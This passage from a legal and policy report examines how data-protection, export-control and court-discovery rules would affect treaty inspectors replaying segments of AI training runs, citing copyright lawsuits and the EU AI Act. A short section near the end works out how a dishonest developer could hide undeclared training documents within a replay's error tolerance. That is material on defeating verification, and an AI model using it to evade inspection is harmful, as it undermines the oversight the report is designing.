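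Customer conversations are more likely to count, but the rule covers only four types of arrangement: data brokerage, vendor agreements, employment and investment. Data brokerage means selling data, licensing access to them or making a similar commercial deal. In one Department of Justice example, an American researcher shares bulk genetic data with a colleague in China for a joint paper, and the rule does not apply because neither side pays the other. An unpaid inspection by the Chinese government would probably fall outside the rule for the same reason.

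That could change if the developer got something valuable in return. In another of the department's examples, a Chinese university gives an American researcher a grant on condition that the researcher shares the data, and this does count as data brokerage. The same might be true of a developer that admitted Chinese inspectors in exchange for permission to sell its model in China. Hiring a Chinese auditing firm would be a vendor agreement, which the rule generally allows only with specified security measures.

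Inviting the inspector to the United States might not help. The rule treats Chinese citizens in the United States as US persons unless the US government has specifically designated them. But an inspector working for Beijing would presumably be giving the Chinese government access, which the rule also covers.

Two exemptions could allow an inspection that the rule would otherwise restrict. One, reproduced by CustomsMobile, covers official US business, including any authorised activity of a federal agency and transactions under an agreement with the US government. If an agency arranged reciprocal inspections with China and made an agreement with the developer to carry them out, the developer could probably rely on this exemption.

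The other exemption covers transactions that federal law requires or authorises, or that take place under an international agreement to which the United States is a party. The rule lists examples, including agreements with China on customs and criminal investigations. It defines "including" to mean "including but not limited to", so a new AI agreement could qualify without changing the rule. The agreement would still have to provide for the disclosure, and a general promise to cooperate on AI safety would be a weak basis for handing over customer conversations.

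### China's approval rules

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. It applies to any data, including copies of public web pages. In serious cases, the authorities can fine a company that breaks the rule up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and suspend its business.

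A US regulator that can impose fines would probably count as a law enforcement body. An international inspectorate that could only report its findings might not, but a Chinese developer would be unwise to rely on that without asking the authorities.

China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, contains the same ban for personal information. It also sets conditions for sending such information to anyone else abroad. Under rules issued in 2024, the main requirements depend on how many people's information the company has exported since 1 January of that year:

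- A company needs a government security assessment to export ordinary information about more than 1 million people, or sensitive information about 10,000 or more.
- For smaller amounts of sensitive information, or ordinary information about at least 100,000 people, it can instead use a standard contract or get a certificate.
- Below 100,000 people, ordinary information generally needs none of these.

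Operators of critical infrastructure need an assessment even for smaller amounts, as does anyone exporting "important data", a category based on possible harm to national security, the economy or public health. The standard contract requires the foreign recipient to accept supervision by the Chinese regulator, which a US government inspector would be unlikely to do.

China has relaxed some of these requirements in its free-trade zones. A zone can publish a "negative list" of data that still need an export procedure, and companies there can export other data without one. China Briefing's *Shanghai Data Export Negative List* (2026) reports that Shanghai has expanded its list system, which makes compliance easier for foreign-invested companies. But these lists concern ordinary business exports and do not remove the need for approval under Article 36.

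A replay also needs a checkpoint and training code, and China has separate export controls on some technology. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that the commerce ministry will require registration before export for 40 more products in AI, biotechnology and solar power. An inspection agreement that covers only training data might therefore leave the inspector unable to run a replay.

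### US export controls on technical information

The EAR and ITAR generally do not cover published information, so they do not restrict most scraped web pages. They could cover an unpublished chip manual or a defence contractor's files. The controls apply to any amount of controlled technology sent directly from the United States, so a single controlled document could prevent the developer from handing over an entire batch.

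US companies sell specialised training data to Chinese AI developers, and these sales may come under closer scrutiny. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that the US government has ignored this trade and could use existing law to stop it. If the government did so, a US developer that had bought similar data might need a licence to show them to a Chinese inspector.

Export controls could also complicate sharing the checkpoint. A Biden-era rule would have put the weights of some advanced models on the EAR's control list, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

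The government can still impose a control at short notice by writing to a particular company. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models for foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that the department lifted the order on 30 June after two weeks of negotiation.

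In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks export controls fit model weights better than remote use of a model, because the weights are the technology itself. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a sign that existing law did not traditionally cover it. Export controls could much more easily stop a Chinese inspector from taking away a checkpoint than from sending prompts to the finished model.

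Under BIS's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers*, sending unclassified technology abroad is not an export if it stays encrypted from sender to recipient, the encryption meets a set standard, and nobody deliberately stores the data in certain countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that China is one of those countries. A US developer could therefore send encrypted files to its own data centre in Switzerland without making an export. But if it gave a Chinese inspector the key, it would need the same permission as for handing over the readable files.

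The ITAR have a similar exclusion in *22 C.F.R. § 120.54*, which applies only if the sender does not intentionally send the data to anyone in a listed country or store them there. China is on this list too, so sending even encrypted files to an inspector in Beijing would be an export.

Using a data centre in a third country could bring in another rule. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, discuss a neutral data centre that both sides have checked and that could run confidential computations. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a US licence to supply advanced chips for a foreign data centre that they know will give a Chinese organisation more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Nvidia's H100 chip is rated at about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 of those chips:

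$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760$$

Inspectors could replay a small segment with fewer chips, though it would take longer. If they needed more chips, the data centre's supplier might need a licence to supply them, even if every document in the batch was public.

### Consent and anonymisation

The GDPR's transfer rules protect the people the data describes, so they allow transfers with those people's explicit consent and do not apply to truly anonymous data. China's personal information law also excludes anonymous data. It often requires people's consent to export their data, but consent does not replace the security assessment, which covers risks to the state as well as to individuals.

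The US bulk-data rule covers personal data, but its purpose is national security. The Department of Justice worries that foreign governments could use the data to blackmail officials or track soldiers. The rule therefore has no general exception for consent and applies even to anonymised or encrypted data. Consent also makes no difference under US export controls or Article 36, which can apply to a batch with no personal data.

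A developer that removes names to satisfy European rules could therefore still break American or Chinese ones.

### How the rules would apply to a US-China exchange

Suppose the United States and China each ask to replay a segment of a training run in the other country, and no treaty covers the inspections. Each segment has 490,000 documents: 440,000 public web pages, 49,000 customer conversations and 1,000 unpublished engineering documents. In each segment, 4,900 of the conversations each reveal a different customer's health problems. The US developer also has customers in Europe.

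The Chinese inspectors could probably receive the web pages without US approval. The bulk-data rule would probably not cover the American customers' conversations, because nobody is paying for the data. Even if it did, one segment would include only 4,900 people, which is below the rule's threshold for health data. Three such segments within 12 months would exceed that threshold, with a total of 14,700 people. If the conversations also included precise location data from more than 1,000 phones, one segment would be enough to exceed the threshold for location data.

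The GDPR would provide no obvious way to transfer the European customers' conversations abroad. Any controlled engineering documents would need a licence from BIS, or from the State Department if they were military. The State Department normally refuses such licences for China.

If the US inspectors counted as law enforcement, they would need Chinese approval for the whole segment, including the public web pages. Exporting the sensitive conversations would separately require a standard contract or certificate, and exporting three similar segments in a calendar year would require a security assessment. If the engineering documents contained important data, exporting even the first segment would require a security assessment.

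US law would therefore allow more of a segment to be shared without official approval. This would make little practical difference, because a single controlled manual in the segment could block Chinese inspectors as completely as Article 36 could block American inspectors.

| Rules | Could they block the inspection without a treaty? | Who could allow it? | What could a treaty change? |
|---|---|---|---|
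| GDPR transfers | Yes, for European customers' data | No one, unless a transfer route applies | Little, unless the EU or the relevant member state joined |
| US bulk-data rule | Probably not, if unpaid | Department of Justice, by licence | It could exempt disclosures under the treaty |
| China's Article 36 | Yes, for all data stored in China | Chinese authorities | It could provide a basis for approval |
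| China's personal information law | Yes | China's internet regulator, for an assessment | It could set its own conditions for exports |
| EAR | Yes, for controlled technology | BIS | BIS could create a licence exception |
| ITAR | Yes, for military technical data | State Department, which normally refuses | Little, without further US action |

A treaty would be most effective where existing rules already allow for one. The US bulk-data rule exempts disclosures under international agreements. China's personal information law lets exporters follow conditions in treaties that China has joined, and Article 36 requires Chinese authorities to consider foreign requests in line with such treaties. China could approve a programme of inspections in advance, but its developers would need clear confirmation that they no longer had to seek approval each time.

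The EAR also include a licence exception for certain exports for official inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. BIS could write a similar exception for exports of specified training data and checkpoints to AI inspectors. Without one, the developer would have to apply for individual licences, and a refusal could stop an inspection that the US government had already promised to allow.

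Military data would be harder to include. A US law from 1990 suspends licences for military exports to China unless the president reports that lifting the suspension is in the national interest. Negotiators might find it easier to leave training runs that use such data out of the treaty, but this would give both sides an obvious way to hide prohibited training.

Even a treaty with full implementing laws in both countries would not resolve the problem of the European customers' data, because the United States and China cannot waive the GDPR. The US developer would need the EU or the relevant member state to join the arrangement, or would have to keep those customers' conversations out of training from the start.

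## How courts and regulators have inspected training data

The most detailed public records of outsiders inspecting a developer's training data come from American copyright lawsuits. Each side in a US lawsuit must normally give the other any relevant evidence, a process called discovery. Authors and publishers have used discovery to search training data for their own works. EU regulators also have inspection powers, but there is no public sign yet that they have used them on training data.

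### The inspection room in the *New York Times* case

The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in December 2023 for training AI models on its articles. The Daily News, several other newspapers and the Center for Investigative Reporting brought similar cases, which the same court is handling. In March 2025, these publishers and Microsoft agreed on rules for inspecting the data Microsoft had used in post-training, the stage after a model's main training on huge amounts of text (pretraining). Microsoft says it took no part in the other stages of training. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in the case, approved the agreement.

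The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re* (2025) requires Microsoft to choose a secure room and supply a laptop with no access to unauthorised computers. Microsoft must provide the data as it normally keeps them, with adequate tools to view and search them. The publishers can add their own software with Microsoft's approval, which it may not unreasonably refuse. The room is open during office hours, but Microsoft must try to keep the data available around the clock for the publishers' long automated searches.

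Nobody may bring in a phone, camera, drive or other recording device. Reviewers can take notes on a separate computer but may not copy any training text. The notes can include statistics, such as the number of matches, and the names of particular files. At the end of each day, reviewers transfer their notes to their own device while Microsoft supervises. Microsoft may watch them work only from outside the room, and only to prevent copying.

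A reviewer who needs an excerpt for a court filing saves it in a special folder with its file name and line numbers. Microsoft then has seven business days to supply a copy or object that the request is excessive or unjustified. If the two sides cannot agree, the publishers can ask the court to decide.

The publishers must name each reviewer at least five business days before that person first sees the data. Reviewers sign a confidentiality agreement, show photo identification and record when they enter and leave. The *Stipulation and Order Regarding Protective Order* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York restricts this class of material mainly to outside lawyers, experts, court staff and up to five in-house lawyers who play no part in competitive or editorial decisions. Four named people at the Times, including its publisher, can also see most of Microsoft's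 material in this class.

The same order lets companies protect their contracts with third parties more strictly. In-house lawyers can see those contracts only if both the company and the third party agree. An in-house lawyer at the Times might therefore be able to read a licensed article in the training data but not the licence. An AI inspector checking whether a developer had broken a licence would need to see both.

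### How other protocols compare

OpenAI had agreed to almost identical rules for its training data, including pretraining data, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order re* (2024). In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the book authors and Anthropic negotiated somewhat looser terms and submitted them to the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Training Data and Source Code Inspection* (2025).

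| | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Post-training data | All relevant training data | Training data and source code |
| Place | Secure site that Microsoft chooses | San Francisco office or another secure site | San Francisco office or another secure site |
| Computer | Isolated laptop | Laptop connected to a host computer that holds the data | Computer with no internet access |
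| Tools | Search tools, plus approved software | Search tools, plus approved software | Python and four data-analysis packages, plus requested software |
| Notice before a new reviewer starts | 5 business days | 5 business days | 3 days |
| Deadline for answering a request for excerpts | 7 business days | 7 business days | 5 business days |
| Larger copies for use elsewhere | No provision | No provision | Parts of the training data, if both sides agree |

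None of these protocols has rules on personal data or on material the developer licensed from others. They protect the developer's secrets and treat a page of someone's medical history the same way as a page of computer code. The confidentiality rules still reduce the risk to that person, but nobody represented them in the negotiations.

### Where the inspection rooms fell short

OpenAI told the court that both sides had relied heavily on searches for matching runs of words in its training data. But reviewers who work on a developer's computers depend on the developer to keep those computers running. In November 2024, the publishers said they would have to redo a week's work because OpenAI engineers had erased some of their search results. They said they had no reason to think the erasure was intentional. OpenAI blamed a system change that the publishers had requested.

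A more serious dispute followed in July 2026, when the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI. According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, they accused it of deleting ChatGPT conversations and of hiding for two years that it had tools to search for their content in its training data and ChatGPT's output. ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports that the accusation relied partly on an OpenAI employee's testimony, and that OpenAI did not immediately respond. If the accusation is true, the publishers were allowed to search the data but lacked the best tools for doing so.

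In another case, *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a judge decided that inspection in a secure room was not enough and ordered OpenAI to turn over one dataset to the authors suing it. The authors had agreed to inspect data in the room on a computer cut off from other networks, according to Law360's *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery* (2024). The dataset, called English Colang and used to train GPT-4, was apparently hard to navigate under those rules, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI ordered to turn over “English Colang Dataset” to book authors* (2025).

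OpenAI offered to hand over only documents of at least 20,000 words, arguing that releasing the rest would be burdensome and put the data on a less secure system. The authors replied that this subset would not reveal every infringement. In January 2025, the judge ordered OpenAI to hand over the complete dataset. According to Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), the judge also kept the dataset's size and technical details secret and told the parties to write a new security protocol. A US court can therefore make a developer give outsiders an exact copy of a training dataset, which a replay on separate machines would require.

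Courts sometimes allow only limited access to training data. According to Debevoise, the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* let authors find out whether their books were in Meta's fine-tuning data but refused to make Meta produce the raw data, because the datasets were so large.

Courts can also restrict who inspects the data. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, a magistrate judge barred a group of artists from showing the defendants' most confidential material to their chosen expert, the computer scientist Ben Zhao. Zhao's laboratory makes software that protects artists' images against AI training. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California left the ban in place in its *Order Denying Relief from Pretrial Order of Magistrate Judge* (2025). Inspectors of training runs may face the same difficulty, because many people with the right skills work for a rival developer or have publicly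 opposed the developer under inspection.

### The dispute over ChatGPT conversations

The *New York Times* case also led to a long dispute over ChatGPT's output logs, which record users' prompts and the model's answers. The publishers wanted the logs to find out whether ChatGPT reproduced their articles, not to inspect training data, so the dispute is only indirect evidence of how a court would treat a request for training batches. But it shows how American judges weigh the privacy of millions of people outside a lawsuit.

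In January 2025, Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve all its logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. The publishers tried again in May, saying that users had deleted a significant number of conversations. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required OpenAI, from then on, to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it. She noted that OpenAI had still not said whether it would do so voluntarily. Three days later, she declined to reconsider. She was concerned that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall might be more likely to delete the evidence.

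OpenAI (2025) objected that the publishers had no evidence of this. It said it already kept tens of billions of conversations that they could sample, and had promised users to erase deleted chats within 30 days. It added that Wang's reasoning made no sense for businesses that connect their own software to its models, because they cannot select individual conversations to delete. District Judge Sidney Stein, who oversees the case, left the order in place in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations because they were infringing copyright.

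The two sides later agreed to end OpenAI's continuing duty to keep logs. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) explains that Wang approved the agreement in October, effective 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside.

The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted 20 million. OpenAI expected to search this sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, but the publishers wanted all of it. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details. She said OpenAI had not explained why de-identification and the existing confidentiality order would fail to protect users, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright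 Suit* (2025).

Wang refused to reconsider on 3 December, and the next day she extended the order to the authors who were also suing OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) then asked Stein to overrule her. It made three main arguments:

- Removing names, contact details and identity numbers does not remove private information such as a medical history or a trading strategy. It can also leave enough detail to identify someone. After AOL published the searches of 650,000 anonymised users in 2006, two Times reporters worked out who one of them was.
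- The users had no part in the lawsuit and no chance to object. In an earlier case, *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, an appeals court had overturned an order to disclose thousands of wiretapped conversations because the trial judge had not first limited it to relevant ones.
- Searches could find the conversations that contained the publishers' work, and software could classify the rest by topic without anyone reading them.

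The publishers' own expert had estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations related to their works. That would be between 200 and 1,200 of the 20 million:

$$20{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00001 = 200 \qquad 20{,}000{,}000 \times 0.00006 = 1{,}200$$

Wang answered that the other conversations mattered too. OpenAI's fair use defence relied partly on ChatGPT's many uses unrelated to news, so the publishers were entitled to test that claim. She accepted that users' privacy concerns were sincere, but relied on three safeguards listed in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026): the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and the confidentiality order.

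Stein upheld Wang's orders on 5 January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang had rejected OpenAI's proposal to search for relevant conversations. Stein found no rule requiring a court to always choose the least burdensome method. He also said the wiretap case was different because its callers did not know they were being recorded, whereas ChatGPT's users had chosen to send their messages to OpenAI. McGuireWoods' *When AI Isn’t Privileged* (2026) notes that another judge in the same district soon cited his view that users' privacy interests are limited.

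Outside lawyers mostly thought the risk was small. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), the privacy lawyer Ryan Kriger says re-identification is a real worry in general, but he finds it hard to imagine the publishers' lawyers attempting it. The law professor Matthew Sag calls OpenAI's objection reasonable as public relations but not as law. These comments apply more to the risk of misuse than to OpenAI's first argument, because a stranger who reads about someone's illness still intrudes on that person's privacy, even without knowing their name.

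On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, in groups of 78 million and 10 million. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as recently discovered. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that they date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, which would make them more useful to the publishers. In the order, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World (2026), Wang told the parties to agree on how to remove identifying details. She said she would explain her reasons in a later opinion.

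The additional logs brought the total to 108 million. The case remains undecided. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, reports that publishers claiming rights in 10.8 million works were waiting in November for a ruling that could settle it without a trial.

A European regulator would probably have given more weight to OpenAI's proposed searches, since the GDPR favours less intrusive methods. The GDPR also restricts sending data abroad, with an exception for transfers necessary for a legal claim. A routine inspection under a treaty would not obviously qualify for that exception.

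### Inspection powers under the EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, national market surveillance authorities check high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The European Commission and its AI Office supervise general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots.

| Article | Who may use it | What they may see | How | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
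| 74 | National authorities | Training, validation and testing datasets of high-risk systems | Full access, including remote access where appropriate | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 91 | Commission | A general-purpose model's documentation and other information needed to check compliance | Formal request to the developer | August 2026 |
| 92 | AI Office, or independent experts the Commission appoints | A general-purpose model, including source code | Through an API (a software connection) or other technical means | August 2026 |

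Article 74 is the only one of the three that expressly mentions training datasets. Authorities may use this power only as far as their work requires. They can also see a system's source code, but only if they need it to check compliance and other tests have proved insufficient.

Article 74 began to apply in August 2026, but regulators can make little use of it until the duties for high-risk systems take effect. The EU has postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). This amendment is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR.

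An inspector's right to the data is less clear for general-purpose models. Developers must document where their training data came from and how they selected it, but this documentation does not contain the data. The Commission could argue that Article 91 covers a particular batch of data because it needs that batch to check whether the documentation is true. A developer could reply that a power to request information does not cover whole datasets, especially since the legislators mentioned datasets in Article 74 but not in Article 91.

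Article 92 has a similar gap. It lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate serious risks across the EU, but access to a finished model and its code would not give an inspector the batches or earlier checkpoints for a replay. The Commission could try to combine the two articles, but a developer that cited them as a legal obligation under the GDPR would be relying on an untested interpretation. A developer that refused would risk a Commission fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

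Article 78, in force since August 2025, requires everyone involved to protect trade secrets and other confidential information. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and must keep them secure and delete them when no longer needed. The Commission and member states can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate secrecy. That would allow some cooperation with a foreign inspectorate, although the GDPR's transfer rules would still apply to personal data.

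As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any request under Article 91 or evaluation under Article 92, and no national authority appears to have reported inspecting a dataset under Article 74. The lack of announcements is weak evidence that nothing has happened, because the AI Office can hold confidential talks with a developer before making a formal request. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply with the rules.

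In the United States, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The commitments are voluntary, and it is not yet clear whether the auditors will see training data.

### How far these cases apply to replay

The lawyers and experts in these cases searched the data for particular works. Nothing in the public record suggests that they trained a model on the data or compared checkpoints, and the equipment in the inspection rooms would have been of little use for this. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each weight and each token. The smaller Olmo 3 model has about 7 billion weights, so a segment of 1,000 of its 4-million-token steps would require

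$$6 \times (7 \times 10^9) \times (4 \times 10^9) \approx 1.7 \times 10^{20} \text{ operations}$$

A laptop that managed 10 trillion operations per second would need more than six months to replay it. The rules on notes would suit a replay better, because they let reviewers take away statistics but not text, and a replay mainly produces one error score per segment.

The safeguards in the ChatGPT dispute are harder to reuse when an inspector needs to replay training exactly. The inspector can still choose a small sample and sign a confidentiality agreement, but names cannot be removed after training because the replay must use the same data. Wang's orders therefore do not show that a US court would order disclosure of the same conversations in their original form.

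Courts can also rely on their power to punish leaks. An American lawyer or expert who leaked training data could face a fine or jail for contempt of court, and the lawyer could lose the right to practise. But a foreign government's inspector may have diplomatic immunity, and the government itself is generally immune from lawsuits in another country's courts.

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a treaty might partly fill this gap. The head of its inspectorate can discipline staff who leak secrets and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that a national court can try them. But the inspectorate is not liable for what its staff disclose, and a government that obtained another country's training data through an inspector could keep using the data.

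## Duties to delete data and the need to keep exact batches

Preparing for a replay can break the law even if no inspector ever sees the data. The developer has to store every batch unchanged until the inspection, and Cankaya and colleagues expect this storage to last as long as the inspection agreement requires. During that time, the developer may become legally required to delete some of the data.

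Many developers would keep their training data anyway. Baker and colleagues note that stored data are useful for debugging and further training runs. But a developer can delete a document from an ordinary research dataset and keep using the rest, which it cannot do with an archive kept for replay.

### Where the duties come from

The GDPR's storage limitation principle allows a developer to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose of processing requires. Once training ends, the developer needs another reason to keep the batches. Inspection could be that reason, but the developer would have to define it as a purpose and set a time limit. In 2025, 32 European privacy regulators looked at how organisations handle deletion. The EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) reports that one organisation applied its longest retention period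 to all its data. A developer that kept every dataset for years in case an inspector wanted some of it would make much the same mistake.

Individuals can also demand deletion. Article 17 of the GDPR, officially *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), requires erasure "without undue delay" on any of six grounds. Four are most relevant to training data: the developer no longer needs the data, the developer processed the data unlawfully, the person has withdrawn consent, or the person has successfully objected to the processing. The developer normally has one month to respond and can extend this by up to two more.

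China's Personal Information Protection Law contains a similar right (*Governing AI Forgetting*, 2026), as does California's Consumer Privacy Act (*Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, 2026). California's right covers information that a business collected from the person, so it applies more readily to chatbot conversations than to scraped web pages.

Duties to delete data also arise outside privacy law, from contracts, court settlements and criminal law. A licence for a news archive may require the developer to destroy its copies when the licence ends. X requires companies that store its posts to delete any that users have deleted. Anthropic agreed to destroy its pirated books as part of a court settlement. If a developer finds child sexual abuse images in a batch, it cannot lawfully keep them for an inspector, even if its inspection agreement requires it to.

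Some developers also promise customers "zero data retention", which means they do not store those customers' prompts. This affects checks on a data centre's everyday work more than replays of training.

A deletion order can cover models trained on the data as well as the data itself. *Governing AI Forgetting* names the photo app Everalbum among companies that kept personal data after people asked them to delete it. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum delete both the photos and the face recognition models it had trained on them. A similar order could force an AI developer to delete the checkpoints that a replay starts from.

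### Whether inspection is an exception

Article 17(3) lists five exceptions to the right to erasure. Three of them might protect an archive of training batches.

A developer can keep data if EU or member state law obliges it to. A statute requiring developers to store their batches for two years would therefore override most erasure requests during that time, but no such statute appears to exist. The AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years, but that documentation only describes the training data.

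As with the legal basis for disclosure, a voluntary commitment to a government or an auditor does not qualify. A US court order, such as the one that made OpenAI keep deleted ChatGPT conversations, does not qualify either.

Another exception lets a developer keep data that it needs to bring or defend a legal claim. This would cover the relevant batches once someone has sued, and probably once a regulator has opened a formal case. It probably would not cover a whole archive kept in case a regulator later makes an accusation. In its 2018 guidance on sending data abroad, the EDPB said that the mere possibility of future proceedings was not enough for a similar exception.

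The exception for scientific research applies if erasure would seriously impair the research. A university replaying a training run for a study could argue that even one missing document would have that effect. But checking a company's compliance may not count as research, as in copyright law.

A voluntary commitment could still help the developer indirectly. It gives the developer a current use for the data, which would make it harder for someone requesting erasure to claim that the data are no longer necessary. The developer could also cite the commitment as a compelling reason to reject an objection. Neither argument would help if the developer had collected the data unlawfully.

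The developer would have to consider each request separately. The EDPB reports that some organisations treat the exceptions as automatic, and that some fail to protect the data they keep, for which they could restrict its use or move it to a separate system. Restriction can itself prevent a replay. While a developer decides on a disputed request, Article 18 may bar it from doing anything with the document except storing it or using it for a few purposes, such as legal claims. A voluntary audit would probably have to wait until the developer had decided.

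### What one missing document does to a replay

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose a batch has 4,000 documents and, for one of the model's weights, their gradients add up to 8,000. The average is 2. The developer then deletes a document whose gradient was 10:

$$\frac{8{,}000}{4{,}000} = 2 \qquad\qquad \frac{8{,}000-10}{3{,}999} \approx 1.998$$

The average falls by 0.1%. If the replay leaves the document's place empty and still divides by 4,000, the average falls by 0.125%, to 1.9975. The developer and inspector would therefore need to agree on how to treat gaps.

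An inspector who demands an exact match would reject this replay. The difference can also last a long time. In an experiment with a small image model, *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022) found that after 95 passes through the data, someone who knew all the data and their order could still tell with 97% accuracy whether training had included particular examples.

An inspector who allows a tolerance might accept the replay. Across all the weights, suppose the deleted document's gradient was ten times as long as the batch's average gradient. This is plausible because the gradients of different documents partly cancel out. If the replay leaves the document's place empty, the batch's gradient changes by

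$$\frac{10}{4{,}000} = 0.0025$$

In the simplest kind of training, where each update is proportional to the gradient, replaying this one step would give a reproduction error of about 0.0025. That is well within a tolerance of 0.01. But a dishonest developer could use the same tolerance to hide four undeclared documents of equal strength that all push the weights in the same direction, or about 16 that push in unrelated directions:

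$$4 \times 0.0025 = 0.01 \qquad\qquad \sqrt{16} \times 0.0025 = 0.01$$

At a tolerance of 0.05, the developer could hide about 400 documents that push in unrelated directions, or a tenth of the batch.

The effect of one document varies a lot. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) replaced single examples while training small models. A large batch usually "drowned out" the change, but the size of the change depended on the example and the stage of training. Examples the model already predicted well had little effect.

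An inspector's ability to detect changes to the data also depends on hardware. Suliman and colleagues could reproduce a training run exactly on the same type of chip with the right settings, but not on a different type. An inspector using the developer's type of chip could therefore notice a single missing document, so an honest developer would have to declare the deletion in advance. An inspector using a different type might miss both an honest deletion and a small undeclared addition.

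### Retraining without the deleted documents

A developer could instead repeat the training without the deleted documents. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, built a system that replaces each deleted document with a blank example given zero weight and keeps the rest of the schedule unchanged. In one test on a model with 2.8 billion parameters, two separate runs that left out the same random 5% of training records produced identical parameters.

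Both runs produced a different model from the original, so they would not help an inspector check the original checkpoints. The developer would have to replace the original model with the retrained one for its records and model to match again.

Doing this for every deletion would be very expensive. Retraining has to start before the model first saw any of the deleted documents. If $m$ documents were scattered at random through a single pass over the data, the developer should expect to repeat about this share of the run, even with a checkpoint in the ideal place:

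$$\frac{m}{m+1}$$

One deletion would mean repeating half the run on average, and 20 would mean repeating 95% of it. In Abdullah X's test, retraining took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

Retraining might also require the developer to keep documents it never used. Developers often remove near-duplicates before training. If a filter keeps one forum post and rejects a similar one, and the first post's writer later has it deleted, rerunning the filter will accept the second post, so the developer may need to have kept it. *Exact Unlearning After Data Curation* (Jayraj, Sahoo and Mittla, 2026) shows for one such filter that the number of future deletions a developer promises to support determines which rejected records it may still need.

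### Five ways to store less

Baker and colleagues list five ways to reduce the risks of storing sensitive data for inspections, mainly with prompts and other usage data in mind. Some of these options work poorly for training.

| Option | How it works | Would it suit training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt small data owners | People who own little of the data vouch for them without further checks | Poorly, because one missing document affects the whole batch |
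| Let owners store their own data | The owner keeps the data and supplies them when asked | For a hospital or a large archive, but not for millions of web authors |
| Store data briefly | The developer deletes the data after perhaps a few days if nothing looks wrong | Yes, if the inspector can replay segments while training continues |
| Store data securely and locally | The developer encrypts the data or keeps them in the owner's country | Yes, but it does not remove a duty to delete them |
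| Store only a sample | The inspector chooses at random from the hashes, and the developer keeps only those data | Yes, if the sample consists of whole segments |

Sampling and short storage would work best together. Suppose a training run has 1,000 segments. The developer gives the inspector the hashes for each segment as it finishes. The inspector then chooses 29 segments at random, enough for a 95% chance of catching a developer that faked one-tenth of all segments. The developer keeps the data for those 29, or 2.9% of the total, and deletes the rest.

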